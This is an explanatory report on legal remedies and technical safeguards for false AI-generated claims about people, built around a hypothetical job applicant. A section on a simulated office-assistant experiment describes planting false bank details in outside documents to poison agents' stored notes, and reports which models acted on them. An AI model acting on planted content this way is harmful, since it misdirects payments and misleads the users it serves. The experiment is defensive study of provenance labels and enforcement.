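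Suppose the hospital buys a background report on Whitlock, and the background-check company's language model generated the sentence about the investigation. Before ordering the report, the hospital must tell her about it in a separate document and get her written permission. The company must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If the hospital plans to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. After rejecting her, it must name the company and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute the contents.

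If Whitlock disputes the sentence, the company must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. It must then correct or delete anything that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The rule on unverifiable information would help her most, because she can't easily prove that the investigation it mentions never happened. If the company can't find a record of that investigation, it must delete the sentence.

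The Act does not guarantee accuracy. A company that reports something false may still have followed reasonable procedures, for example if it correctly copied a court record that looked reliable. A company that let a model write about applicants and never compared the text with its sources would find it much harder to argue that its procedures were reasonable.

The timing also favours the employer. The Act sets no minimum wait between the first notice and the rejection. Employers commonly wait about five business days, but an investigation can take 30 days. The Act doesn't require the hospital to keep the post open. An insurer need only give notice after its decision.

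Companies that supply information to an agency must also investigate a dispute once the agency notifies them of it, as Orrick (2026), another law firm, explains in an account of a student loan case. An agency that investigates a dispute badly can also be sued over the investigation itself. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. She accused three agencies of failing to reinvestigate properly, and the court refused to dismiss her claim.

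### When a false entry does no legal harm

A false entry that nobody outside the company that holds it has read may not support a claim in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The class action covered 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, but TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue.

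In 2021, the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm that federal courts require. The other 6,332 could not recover damages there, although their files contained the same kind of error. Whitlock would have a similar problem if a company had stored the false sentence in its database but no employer had received it.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a case about a people-search website, the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs in federal court to show a concrete injury. Thomas Robins, who was looking for work, complained that the site wrongly described him as married, employed, well off and highly educated, which he argued could make employers think he was overqualified. According to the employment law firm Littler, more claims have begun or stayed in state courts since that ruling. A California appeal court decided in 2022 that plaintiffs need a concrete injury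 there too, and the state's appeal courts have since divided on the question.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold on 20 January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests this could be the first case to argue that an AI hiring tool violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

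Eightfold's software gives applicants a score from 0 to 5 for their "likelihood of success". Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint alleges that the software builds profiles from social media, location data and online activity as well as applications, and that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their files. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the profiles can also include labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

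The two women have to prove that Eightfold sold consumer reports without following the Act, for example by giving applicants no way to review and correct their reports. They don't have to prove that their scores were wrong or biased. They are also suing under a similar California law from 1975.

Eightfold denies the allegations. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* quotes the company as saying that its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". In April, Eightfold moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants provide for an employer's internal use, as summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it does not compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in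 support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

The two sides therefore disagree about the facts as well as the law. If Eightfold adds information from the web to an applicant's profile, it looks like a background-check company. If it only compares a CV with a job description for the employer who received both, it looks more like the employer's own software.

The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing, which advertises more than 1.5 billion data points and the profiles of more than a billion people. A score for Kistler could reflect patterns in those people's careers without including any facts about her from outside her CV. A court would then have to decide whether applying those patterns to her CV is "evaluating" information about her in order to supply a report.

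Jon Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, sides with Eightfold. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), he proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He argues that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

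The comparison works for storage but less well for a product that rates people. Polenberg also argues that AI produces a result only when somebody activates it, but a credit bureau produces a report when a lender asks for one, too. His questions are more useful than that argument because the answers could differ between two customers of the same software. An employer that turned off every outside source would have more control over the result than one that accepted the supplier's profiles.

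After Eightfold moved the case to federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled as of Epstein Becker Green's review, around September. A ruling for the applicants on the motion would let the case continue but would not establish that Eightfold broke the law.

Even if applicants finally win, they might not see everything. ZwillGen explains that if match scores are consumer reports, suppliers would need procedures for accuracy and disputes, and employers would have to send notices. But the Act lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask to see their files, so applicants might have to rely on the employer's duty to send a copy of the report before rejecting them. The right to dispute an entry would also be of little use if the report gave only a score.

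### Guidance that the government withdrew

The applicants' argument once had support from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act. In October 2024 it issued guidance on "background dossiers" and algorithmic scores for workers. According to the guidance as quoted in the complaint, a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collected data "to train an algorithm that produces scores" about workers for employers, or if it drew on public data or data from its other customers.

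The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal left the Act unchanged, as Epstein Becker Green emphasises, and the guidance had never bound the courts. The applicants can still use its reasoning but can no longer present it as the government's current view. The withdrawal also makes the bureau less likely to bring such cases, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

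### An employer's own chatbot query

The recruiter in Whitlock's case asked a chatbot directly. Such a query normally falls outside the Act because the hospital is gathering information for its own use, not supplying reports to third parties. The same applies to a manager who searches the web for an applicant's name.

A chatbot company supplies text to other people, and charges for it on paid accounts. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act treats a company as a consumer reporting agency only if it gathers or evaluates information about consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports". That purpose is harder to show for a general chatbot, which writes recipes and computer code as well as profiles of applicants. OpenAI's terms of use, as revised in 2024, also told users not to use output about a person for decisions on matters such as employment, credit or insurance.

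Such terms support the company's position but may not settle it. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2013, after a case about a mobile app for criminal-record searches, that a disclaimer alone does not exempt a company from the Act. If a supplier advertised its chatbot for checking applicants, small print forbidding that use would be a weak defence.

The same false sentence can therefore create quite different duties:

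| How the sentence reaches the hospital | Does the Act probably apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter asks a general chatbot | No | The hospital gathers the information itself |
| The hospital's own software summarises her CV and letter | Probably not | The result stays inside the hospital |
| Hiring software adds facts from outside sources | Possibly | *Kistler* may help to settle this |
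| A background-check company sells a generated profile | Yes | The company supplies reports to third parties |
| Her last employer writes a letter about her | Usually not | The Act exempts accounts of the writer's own dealings with her |

In the first two rows, Whitlock has no right under the Act to a copy, a notice or a correction, so an employer has fewer duties to her under the Act when it researches her less formally. Other laws may still apply. Illinois, for instance, requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, but that notice doesn't reveal the false sentence.

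### What European law requires of the hospital

If the hospital were in the European Union, it would have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even if the recruiter had written the note by hand in its applicant system. The GDPR applies to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The hospital is the controller of its file on Whitlock, no matter which chatbot wrote the text or whether anyone paid to use the chatbot. British law has largely the same rules.

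Personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions about a person also count as personal data.

Whether a record is accurate depends on its purpose. "Whitlock left after an investigation" is inaccurate if there was no investigation. "A chatbot stated that Whitlock left after an investigation, and nobody has checked this" could be accurate as a record of what the chatbot wrote. That record would not justify rejecting her, and a hospital with no good reason to keep it should delete it.

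Whitlock can ask for a copy of her data and any available information about its source, and the hospital normally has a month to reply. This is a great advantage over American law because she can ask without knowing that the sentence exists. If the hospital kept no record of the chatbot, however, its reply may name only the recruiter as the source. The GDPR has no general rule that employers must keep prompts and drafts, although California has made such a rule for police who write reports with AI.

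She can then demand a correction. While the hospital checks her objection, she can require it to *restrict* the data, which broadly means storing the sentence without using it. After a correction, the hospital must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, such as a recruitment agency that received the profile, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The hospital is also responsible for its own copies, so it would have to correct the shortlist memo as well as the recruiter's note.

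The procedure also has weaknesses. Whitlock has to think of asking, and the hospital may believe the sentence and refuse her request, in which case she would have to complain to a regulator or go to court.

### Limits on automated decisions

The GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people usually keep the right to have a person review the result and to contest it.

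In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice applied this rule to the company itself. It held that a credit score could be an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. A supplier therefore can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to its customer. The ruling is final as an interpretation of EU law, but national courts must apply it to the facts of each case. In 2025 the same court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data.

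Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more solely automated decisions than its previous rules did, as long as people receive information about them, can contest the outcome and can obtain human intervention. Decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

None of this necessarily helps when a person makes the decision after reading a false summary. The manager who rejected Whitlock actually read her file, so the decision was not solely automated. Whitlock would have to rely on the accuracy rules instead.

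### The regulators and ChatGPT

In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published its preliminary views on ChatGPT. It concluded that the accuracy principle applies to ChatGPT's output. It also found that warning users the output may be wrong is useful but not enough for the company to comply, because users are likely to take statements about people as facts.

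The taskforce did not find that OpenAI had broken the law, and it did not specify an acceptable error rate. It coordinated investigations by national regulators, and its report does not bind them or the courts.

The Austrian campaign group noyb has tested the principle with complaints about two people. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block the answer only by also blocking other information about the complainant. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to the Irish regulator because OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin.

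In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint with the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web and no longer repeated the story, though noyb objected that the false information could remain in the model.

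No regulator is known to have issued a final decision on accuracy in either case. The complaints document what the models produced and what noyb thinks the law requires, but they don't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

### Correcting a file and correcting a model

The hospital can find the sentence about Whitlock, change it and log the change. A developer can't open an entry for Holmen in a model, because the model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical parameters that it also uses to write about many other people. The false story might not have been stored at all, since a model can generate it from common patterns in crime reporting.

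Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data, so a right to correction can apply to its input and output but not to the model itself. That December, however, the European Data Protection Board held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case, partly by how likely the model is to reveal such data.

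Technical difficulty is not a complete excuse under either view, since the law still covers the output. Developers have several ways to change the output without rebuilding the model, but each has a drawback. A web search can supply the right facts, but only for people with reliable pages about them. A filter can stop false answers about a person, but if it blocks a name, it also blocks answers about everyone else with that name. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely accused of bribery.

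Retraining may not be enough either, since the retrained model in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment still failed when a decision depended on the corrected fact. Correcting the model also wouldn't correct copies of its earlier output. If an employer had pasted the murder story into a file on Holmen before the web search was added, the story would still be there. For someone in Whitlock's position, correcting the file is easier and more urgent than correcting the model.

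### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe it

In American defamation law, a plaintiff generally has to show that the publisher made a false statement of fact to someone other than the plaintiff, was at fault, and caused harm, though courts sometimes presume harm. Private people usually have to show at least negligence, while public figures have to show *actual malice*, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true.

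Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had given ChatGPT a link to another lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link, but then produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. The real lawsuit did not mention Walters.

Riehl had access to the real document, found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and never published it. In May 2025 the trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. It found that, given the warnings and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his place would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had failed to prove negligence or actual malice, and had not been harmed in a way that entitled him to damages.

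The judgment ended the case in that court, but it doesn't bind judges in other states. It is also little help in cases where the reader believes the output. Riehl was checking a source, while Whitlock's manager had only a file and used it to reject her. As a private person, Whitlock would not have to prove actual malice merely to establish fault, and losing a job is a more obvious harm.

### Starbuck and Keene: cases that may continue

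Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that Google's former chatbot Bard accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and produced arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

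Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents at this stage. A judge considering a motion to dismiss asks whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Starbuck has therefore not yet had to prove what Bard wrote, who read it or that Google was at fault.

Under this generous standard, Adams declined to rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that the chatbot could examine its own programming. Starbuck had relied on the chatbot's own statements to allege that Google deliberately built in a bias against him. But a chatbot can write a plausible account of its own design without any access to the facts, so Starbuck will need better evidence if the case goes to trial.

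In September 2026, a court allowed part of another defamation case, *Keene v. Google*, to proceed. As with Starbuck's case, that decision doesn't establish that Google is liable.

| Case or complaint | Position reached | Does it settle the main question? |
|---|---|---|
| *TransUnion v. Ramirez* | Supreme Court ruling, 2021 | Yes, on concrete harm in federal courts |
| SCHUFA | Court of Justice ruling, 2023 | Yes, on how to interpret the EU rule |
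| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Only between Walters and OpenAI |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Dismissal refused, July 2026 | No |
| *Keene v. Google* | Part may proceed, September 2026 | No |
| *Kistler v. Eightfold* | Hearing in August 2026, no ruling by about September | No |
| noyb's two complaints | No known final decision on accuracy | No |

### Disclaimers, warnings and repetition

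In *Walters*, the disclaimer counted because the reader had seen it and had other reasons for doubt. A similar disclaimer would be less useful against a claim by Whitlock, because the hiring manager never saw the chat window. But the chatbot's maker would argue that it had warned the recruiter, the only person the chatbot had addressed.

A complaint about a specific error changes a company's legal position more than a general warning does, because a company that knows a statement is false has more difficulty arguing that it repeated the statement innocently. Walters did not ask OpenAI for a correction before suing, which helped rule out punitive damages under Georgia law. Starbuck, by contrast, alleges that Google knew about the false statements and failed to stop them. But a model can make the same accusation in different words, so proof that a company knew about one output may not prove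 that it knew about the next.

Repeating a defamatory statement is usually a new publication, and the person who repeats it can't escape liability just by naming the source. "According to ChatGPT, Whitlock was investigated" could therefore be as defamatory as the accusation without the attribution. The original publisher may also be liable for repetition that it could reasonably foresee. AI companies advertise their products for writing documents, so they should expect users to copy the output, though they can point to terms that forbid using it for decisions about people.

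The hospital would also have defences. American courts commonly give employers a *qualified privilege* for good-faith communications to people who need them for their work. The privilege can fail if the sender acted maliciously or, in some states, recklessly, but the recruiter simply trusted the chatbot. In some states, a message between colleagues may not even count as publication. Defamation claims also expire quickly, after one year in California and England, although courts sometimes allow more time when the statement was hidden in a confidential file.

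In these cases, what the reader believed matters as much as what the publisher did. Walters's claim faced a difficulty because Riehl did not believe the chatbot's statement about him. Ashley MacIsaac's claim against Google does not have that difficulty, because a concert host believed the summary that led to it, but a court has yet to decide whether Google is responsible.

### Who bears the loss when a user copies a claim

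If an American recruiter copies the false sentence straight from a general chatbot, Whitlock will probably bear the loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't require the hospital to tell her about it. If she finds out anyway and sues, the hospital can rely on its privilege, and the AI company can point to its warnings and to the recruiter's decision to copy the text. She might win against either, but she would have to pay for a lawsuit whose outcome is hard to predict.

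She is better off if the hospital bought the sentence from a background-check company. For a wilful violation of the Act, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, plus possible punitive damages and legal fees. For a negligent violation, she has to prove her actual loss. But the Act limits defamation claims against the company and the hospital over information in the report, unless they acted with malice or wilful intent to injure her.

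In Europe, the hospital bears more of the risk. It has to correct the file at its own expense, and Whitlock can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. She still has to show that the false sentence harmed her. If there were four equally good finalists, for example, she lost only a one-in-four chance of the job, and courts in different countries may value that chance differently.

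An employer that has to pay a claim may try to recover the money from its software supplier. Epstein Becker Green warns that some contracts cap the supplier's liability at the subscription fees and include no promise of legal compliance. If a hospital pays $20,000 a year for a hiring tool with such a cap and loses a $200,000 claim, it might recover at most $20,000. The supplier would have little financial reason to prevent the next error.

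Courts may shift more of the risk to suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against the company that makes the screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. That case is also unfinished. Because it concerns unequal treatment, it would not by itself give Whitlock a remedy for one false sentence. The hospital would probably have hired another payroll manager by the time she proved that no investigation took place.

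## Safeguards that keep a generated claim marked as unverified

A lawsuit could compensate Whitlock only after she had lost the job. The hospital could act earlier by storing the sentence about the investigation with a warning that nobody has checked the claim. That warning would have to stay with the claim when the recruiter pastes it, the colleague repeats it in a memo and the AI feature includes it in a briefing.

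### A record for a single claim

The hospital needs to store each claim in the profile as a separate record, because it can't give the false sentence a different status from the four accurate ones if they are all in one block of text. Each record needs a *verification status* of unverified, confirmed against a named source, disputed or withdrawn. The table shows an example, with invented dates, for the version of the case in which the chatbot distorted the employer's letter.

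| Field | When the recruiter saves the profile | After somebody opens the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Whitlock left her last employer after an investigation into payroll irregularities" | Same text, hidden from the hiring manager |
| Model and date | Chatbot's name and version, 2 November 2026 | Unchanged |
| Supporting passage | Letter, second paragraph: "left during a routine payroll audit" | Same passage, marked as not supporting the claim |
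| Independent sources | 0 | 0 |
| Verification status | Unverified | Withdrawn |
| Checked by, and against what | Nobody | The recruiter, against the letter, 4 November |
| Expiry date | 2 December 2026 | No longer needed |
| Recipients | A colleague and the briefing software | The same two, each with a correction |

The number of independent sources starts at zero because the link shows only where the chatbot may have found the claim. Changes of status follow a few rules:

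- Every generated claim starts as unverified, however plausible it looks.
- A claim becomes confirmed only when a named person finds support for it in a source that doesn't itself rest on the claim, and records the passage.
- The confirmation covers that wording only. A shortened version starts again as unverified, with a link to the original.
- An objection from the person described, or a source that contradicts the claim, makes it disputed. Nobody may use it in a decision until somebody has settled the dispute.
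- A claim that fails a check becomes withdrawn, and everyone who received it gets a correction.
- Repetition never confirms a claim, and neither does a second model's agreement.

Two models can make the same mistake if they learned from much of the same text or read the same letter. Their agreement may still make a claim somewhat more likely to be true. But "confirmed" should mean that somebody has opened a source, and the manager can't infer that from a high probability. Disagreement is more useful because it can be used to flag a claim for a person to review, which adds only one extra check.

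An unverified claim should be removed from the file on its expiry date, so that nobody later assumes it is reliable because it has been there a long time. The hospital may still need the text if Whitlock complains, so it could keep a copy in a log that hiring managers can't open.

### Links from each sentence to its source

Software can store the source passage for each generated sentence, so that one click opens the employer's letter at the right line. Suppose tracing a sentence takes two minutes without a link and 30 seconds with one. Checking five sentences for each of 200 applicants would take about 8 hours with links, instead of 33 without them.

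The link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. Wang and colleagues call a link a "candidate" if it shows only that a passage may have contributed to a claim, and they record support separately. They use "attributable hallucination" for a claim that comes from a source that doesn't support it. The change from "audit" to "investigation" is an example, since the link leads to the right letter but the word in the letter is "audit". Unsupported claims with working links were also common when Fan and colleagues tested models that could search the web.

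If the chatbot has confused two people, the link leads to a genuine article about a different Carol Whitlock. The record should therefore note which details, such as an employer or a date of birth, match the source to the applicant. Links also can't expose omissions, because they are attached only to statements the chatbot included.

Readers also need permission to open the source. Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. Officers see a transcript beside the draft. But according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), users with a newly created role can read transcripts but not play the recordings unless an administrator changes the setting. An officer with that role could check the draft against the transcript, but couldn't check the transcript against the recording.

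### Labels that a rewrite cannot change

The hospital's software can keep each claim's verification status in a field that a model can read but not edit. When the AI feature summarizes the file, the software attaches "unverified" to the claim again, whatever the model has written. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, correct labels almost entirely stopped models from accepting weakly sourced claims, but models followed wrong labels nearly as consistently.

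A common format would let one company's software pass a label to another's. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a format that describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In Whitlock's case, the letter and the sentence are entities, the summarising is an activity, and the recruiter and the chatbot are agents. If the software also recorded that the memo and the briefing derive from the sentence, it could count the three mentions as one source. PROV doesn't establish whether the sentence is true, so somebody still has to check it.

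Someone with access to the database could also alter a label later. A *tamper-evident* log exposes such changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one. If an old entry is changed, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what AI systems do and found little reporting of such protection. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the complete chain of provenance.

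A label stored in a separate field is lost when a colleague copies the claim into an email. The applicant system could add a fixed warning to any text copied or exported from it, such as "Unverified, written by a chatbot on 2 November", though someone could delete it. Suppliers would have to change their software to do this, and readers may stop noticing a label that appears on almost every line. Marking only the doubtful claims would be worse, because readers may assume that the unmarked ones have been checked.

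### Labels on an agent's stored notes

AI agents often keep notes from one session to the next, so a note that an employer investigated Whitlock could outlast the web page it came from. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of labelling such notes with their source, using a simulated office assistant that handled payments and contacts for twenty invented companies.

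In each run of 60 sessions, Motwani planted 30 harmful items in outside documents, such as a false bank account for a supplier, and the user later made requests that depended on them. Fifteen genuine details also appeared only in outside documents. Motwani tested six models without labels, with labels the models could see, and with labels the surrounding software enforced. When the software enforced labels, a payment or message based on an outside note needed approval from the user, simulated by a program. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns come from runs without planted items.

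| Model | Planted items that worked: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking the user: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
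| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Visible labels were almost enough for four of the models, but Llama largely ignored them. Motwani still sees a case for enforcement, because an office may not know which kind of model its supplier uses and an update can change how a model behaves. The few planted items that worked on Llama under enforcement got through because the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten, approved them. When the user approved half of the bad requests, 15 per cent of the planted items worked.

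With enforcement, every model completed 86 per cent of requests without the user's help. The other 14 per cent came from 15 genuine outside details in 105 requests, each of which required one exchange with the user. The software stored the user's answer as trusted and never asked again, so the number of questions grows with the number of different facts, however often the agent uses them. A recruiter would face many more questions because every applicant's file contains new facts, but once one person has confirmed a claim, later readers don't have to check it again.

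Labels without enforcement were more disruptive for the cautious models, because the software merged notes on the same topic and gave the result the lowest level of trust. After a user confirmed a supplier's account, the next merge could mark the user's answer as untrusted and give it an expiry date. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned a detail the user had already supplied. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted notes. Hiring software should likewise keep a recruiter's observation separate from a web search result, even if both are about the same job.

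Expiry also removed useful information. Outside notes expired after 20 sessions, and under enforcement, 1 to 7 per cent of requests needed a detail that had expired or that the model had never saved.

When Sonnet had only untrusted notes to go on, it never used them to make a payment or send data, but it did use them in 74 of 156 requests for a draft. GPT-6.1 Terra used them in 107 of 114 such requests. This is worrying for hiring because the enforcement rules applied only to actions, and a briefing for an interview panel is a draft. A hospital would therefore need stricter rules than Motwani's to keep unverified claims out of briefings unless they are labeled as unverified.

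The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. This matters less for a chatbot's accidental errors, which aren't designed to evade a label. A greater problem is that the simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a recruiter doesn't know why Whitlock left her last job. Motwani also cites a smaller study by Kwon in which a simple "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

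### Keeping the first draft: Draft One and SB 524

When a signed report contains a false sentence, the AI's first draft can help show whether the model or the signer introduced it. In Victoria, investigators had no draft and never learned what ChatGPT had written. In the United States, the same question led to a dispute over Draft One.

Officers edit the AI-written text from Axon's Draft One, sign a statement that they have reviewed it, and paste it into the police file. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every version of a report they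 type.

A Draft One police report, unlike one typed in a word processor, is written by both an officer and a program. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. If the report records an agreement or a confession, a defence lawyer needs to know whether the officer remembers it or the program inferred it. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

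California's governor signed a law on such reports, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, each police agency must:

- have a policy that AI-assisted reports name the program and prominently disclose the use of AI, either on each page or within the text;
- require in that policy that the officer sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
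- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report;
- keep a log for the same period of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

The law doesn't treat a draft as the officer's statement. It applies to programs that write reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot. It sets no penalty for violations.

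Draft One could not comply as it then worked. EFF wrote that departments would have to save the drafts themselves, stop using the program or get Axon to change it. Axon then announced a setting, due in December 2025, that keeps the first draft. The setting is off by default and doesn't save the versions between the first draft and the final report.

Even with this setting, a false detail in the first draft may have come from the officer. Officers can dictate or type extra details beforehand, and Draft One doesn't store what they enter. Departments can also choose to delete drafts along with the recordings. If a department keeps its reports longer than its recordings, that choice would break the law, and Axon advises against it.

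The evidence of compliance is mainly policies. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued the day before the law took effect, met the requirement for a policy and stated that the department authorised no generative AI for reports. This may change. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) describes the department's July 2026 request for information about such programs, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million.

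*Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a staff newsletter from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, listed the new duties in mid-December and added that a formal policy was "expected to follow". These documents show that the two agencies knew about the law. An auditor could test whether agencies that use AI obey the law by asking for the first draft and the log behind each report in a random sample.

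A hospital could keep the chatbot's first profile of Whitlock, the recruiter's prompt and the letter. Text takes up little space, but the hospital would have more personal data to protect and eventually delete. The hiring manager would also get no warning from a stored draft before the decision, so keeping it would help mainly if somebody complained later.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

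An employer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in some of the profiles they check. Airports have long tested security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Axon's Draft One offers police departments a crude safeguard as an option. After an officer accepts a draft, the program adds absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer looked at the report, but not that they checked it against the recording. Axon gives no figures on whether the setting leads officers to correct more real errors.

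A more realistic planted error would change "audit" to "investigation" and leave the letter as it was. The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers have missed, a method that software testers call *error seeding*:

real errors present ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

Suppose reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70 per cent, and 28 real ones. This suggests that the profiles contained about 40 real errors, of which the reviewers missed about 12. With only 50 planted errors, the 70 per cent is uncertain by about plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the reviewers could have missed anywhere from 6 to 21 real errors. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If an office planted only obvious errors, its reviewers would probably find them all, and the office would wrongly conclude that they had missed nothing.

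Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and a missed one could harm a real applicant. An office can avoid that harm by planting errors only in the files of invented applicants, although reviewers may learn to recognise those files.

### Blocking a rejection based on an unverified claim

The applicant system could block a rejection until someone confirms or removes every unverified claim in the file that might harm the applicant. Draft One already has a simple block of this kind. It leaves a bracketed gap where the recording lacks a detail, and an officer can't submit a report that still contains such a gap.

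Motwani's experiment suggests that blocks can work well on AI agents, which have to act through the software. But a hiring manager can get round a block by giving another reason, such as a stronger candidate, and the claim may still influence the manager after its removal. It would be safer to hide a damaging claim from the manager until somebody has checked it. This delays decisions, though, and if the check never happens, the manager may appoint someone without learning of a real problem.

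### Asking the person before deciding

Whitlock is more likely than anyone at the hospital to know whether her last employer investigated her. The hospital could send her the sentence and its source before deciding, and give her five working days to reply. Before American employers reject an applicant because of a report they bought, they have to send the applicant a copy, but they have no such duty when a recruiter asks a chatbot about an applicant. Adé, Shambaugh and MacIsaac all recognised false statements about themselves, but only after the damage had begun.

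An employer can also use replies to decide which claims to check. In the earlier screening example, a model produced 90 true flags and 50 false ones. If 80 per cent of the people with a false flag object, and 20 per cent of those with a true one, the employer has 58 disputed flags to check instead of 140, and 40 of the 58 are false. Of the 82 undisputed flags, 10 are false, or about 12 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the original 140.

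This method misses people who don't see the message or are afraid to argue with a possible employer. Few people will report a flattering error. Someone whose employer did investigate them may also deny it, so the hospital should mark a claim as disputed after an objection rather than withdraw it. If the claim is really about the other Carol Whitlock, the message could reveal that woman's private affairs to a stranger. The hospital should therefore rule out a mix-up as far as it can before sending the message.

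### Sending corrections to everyone who has a copy

When a claim is withdrawn, the hospital can use the list of recipients to see who needs a correction. It can then correct the memo and the briefing and rerun any score that used them. Motwani tested this method by retracting every document that contained a planted item. This removed all the planted items when the notes carried labels, but without labels between 67 and 93 per cent of the saved items remained, because nothing linked the notes to the documents.

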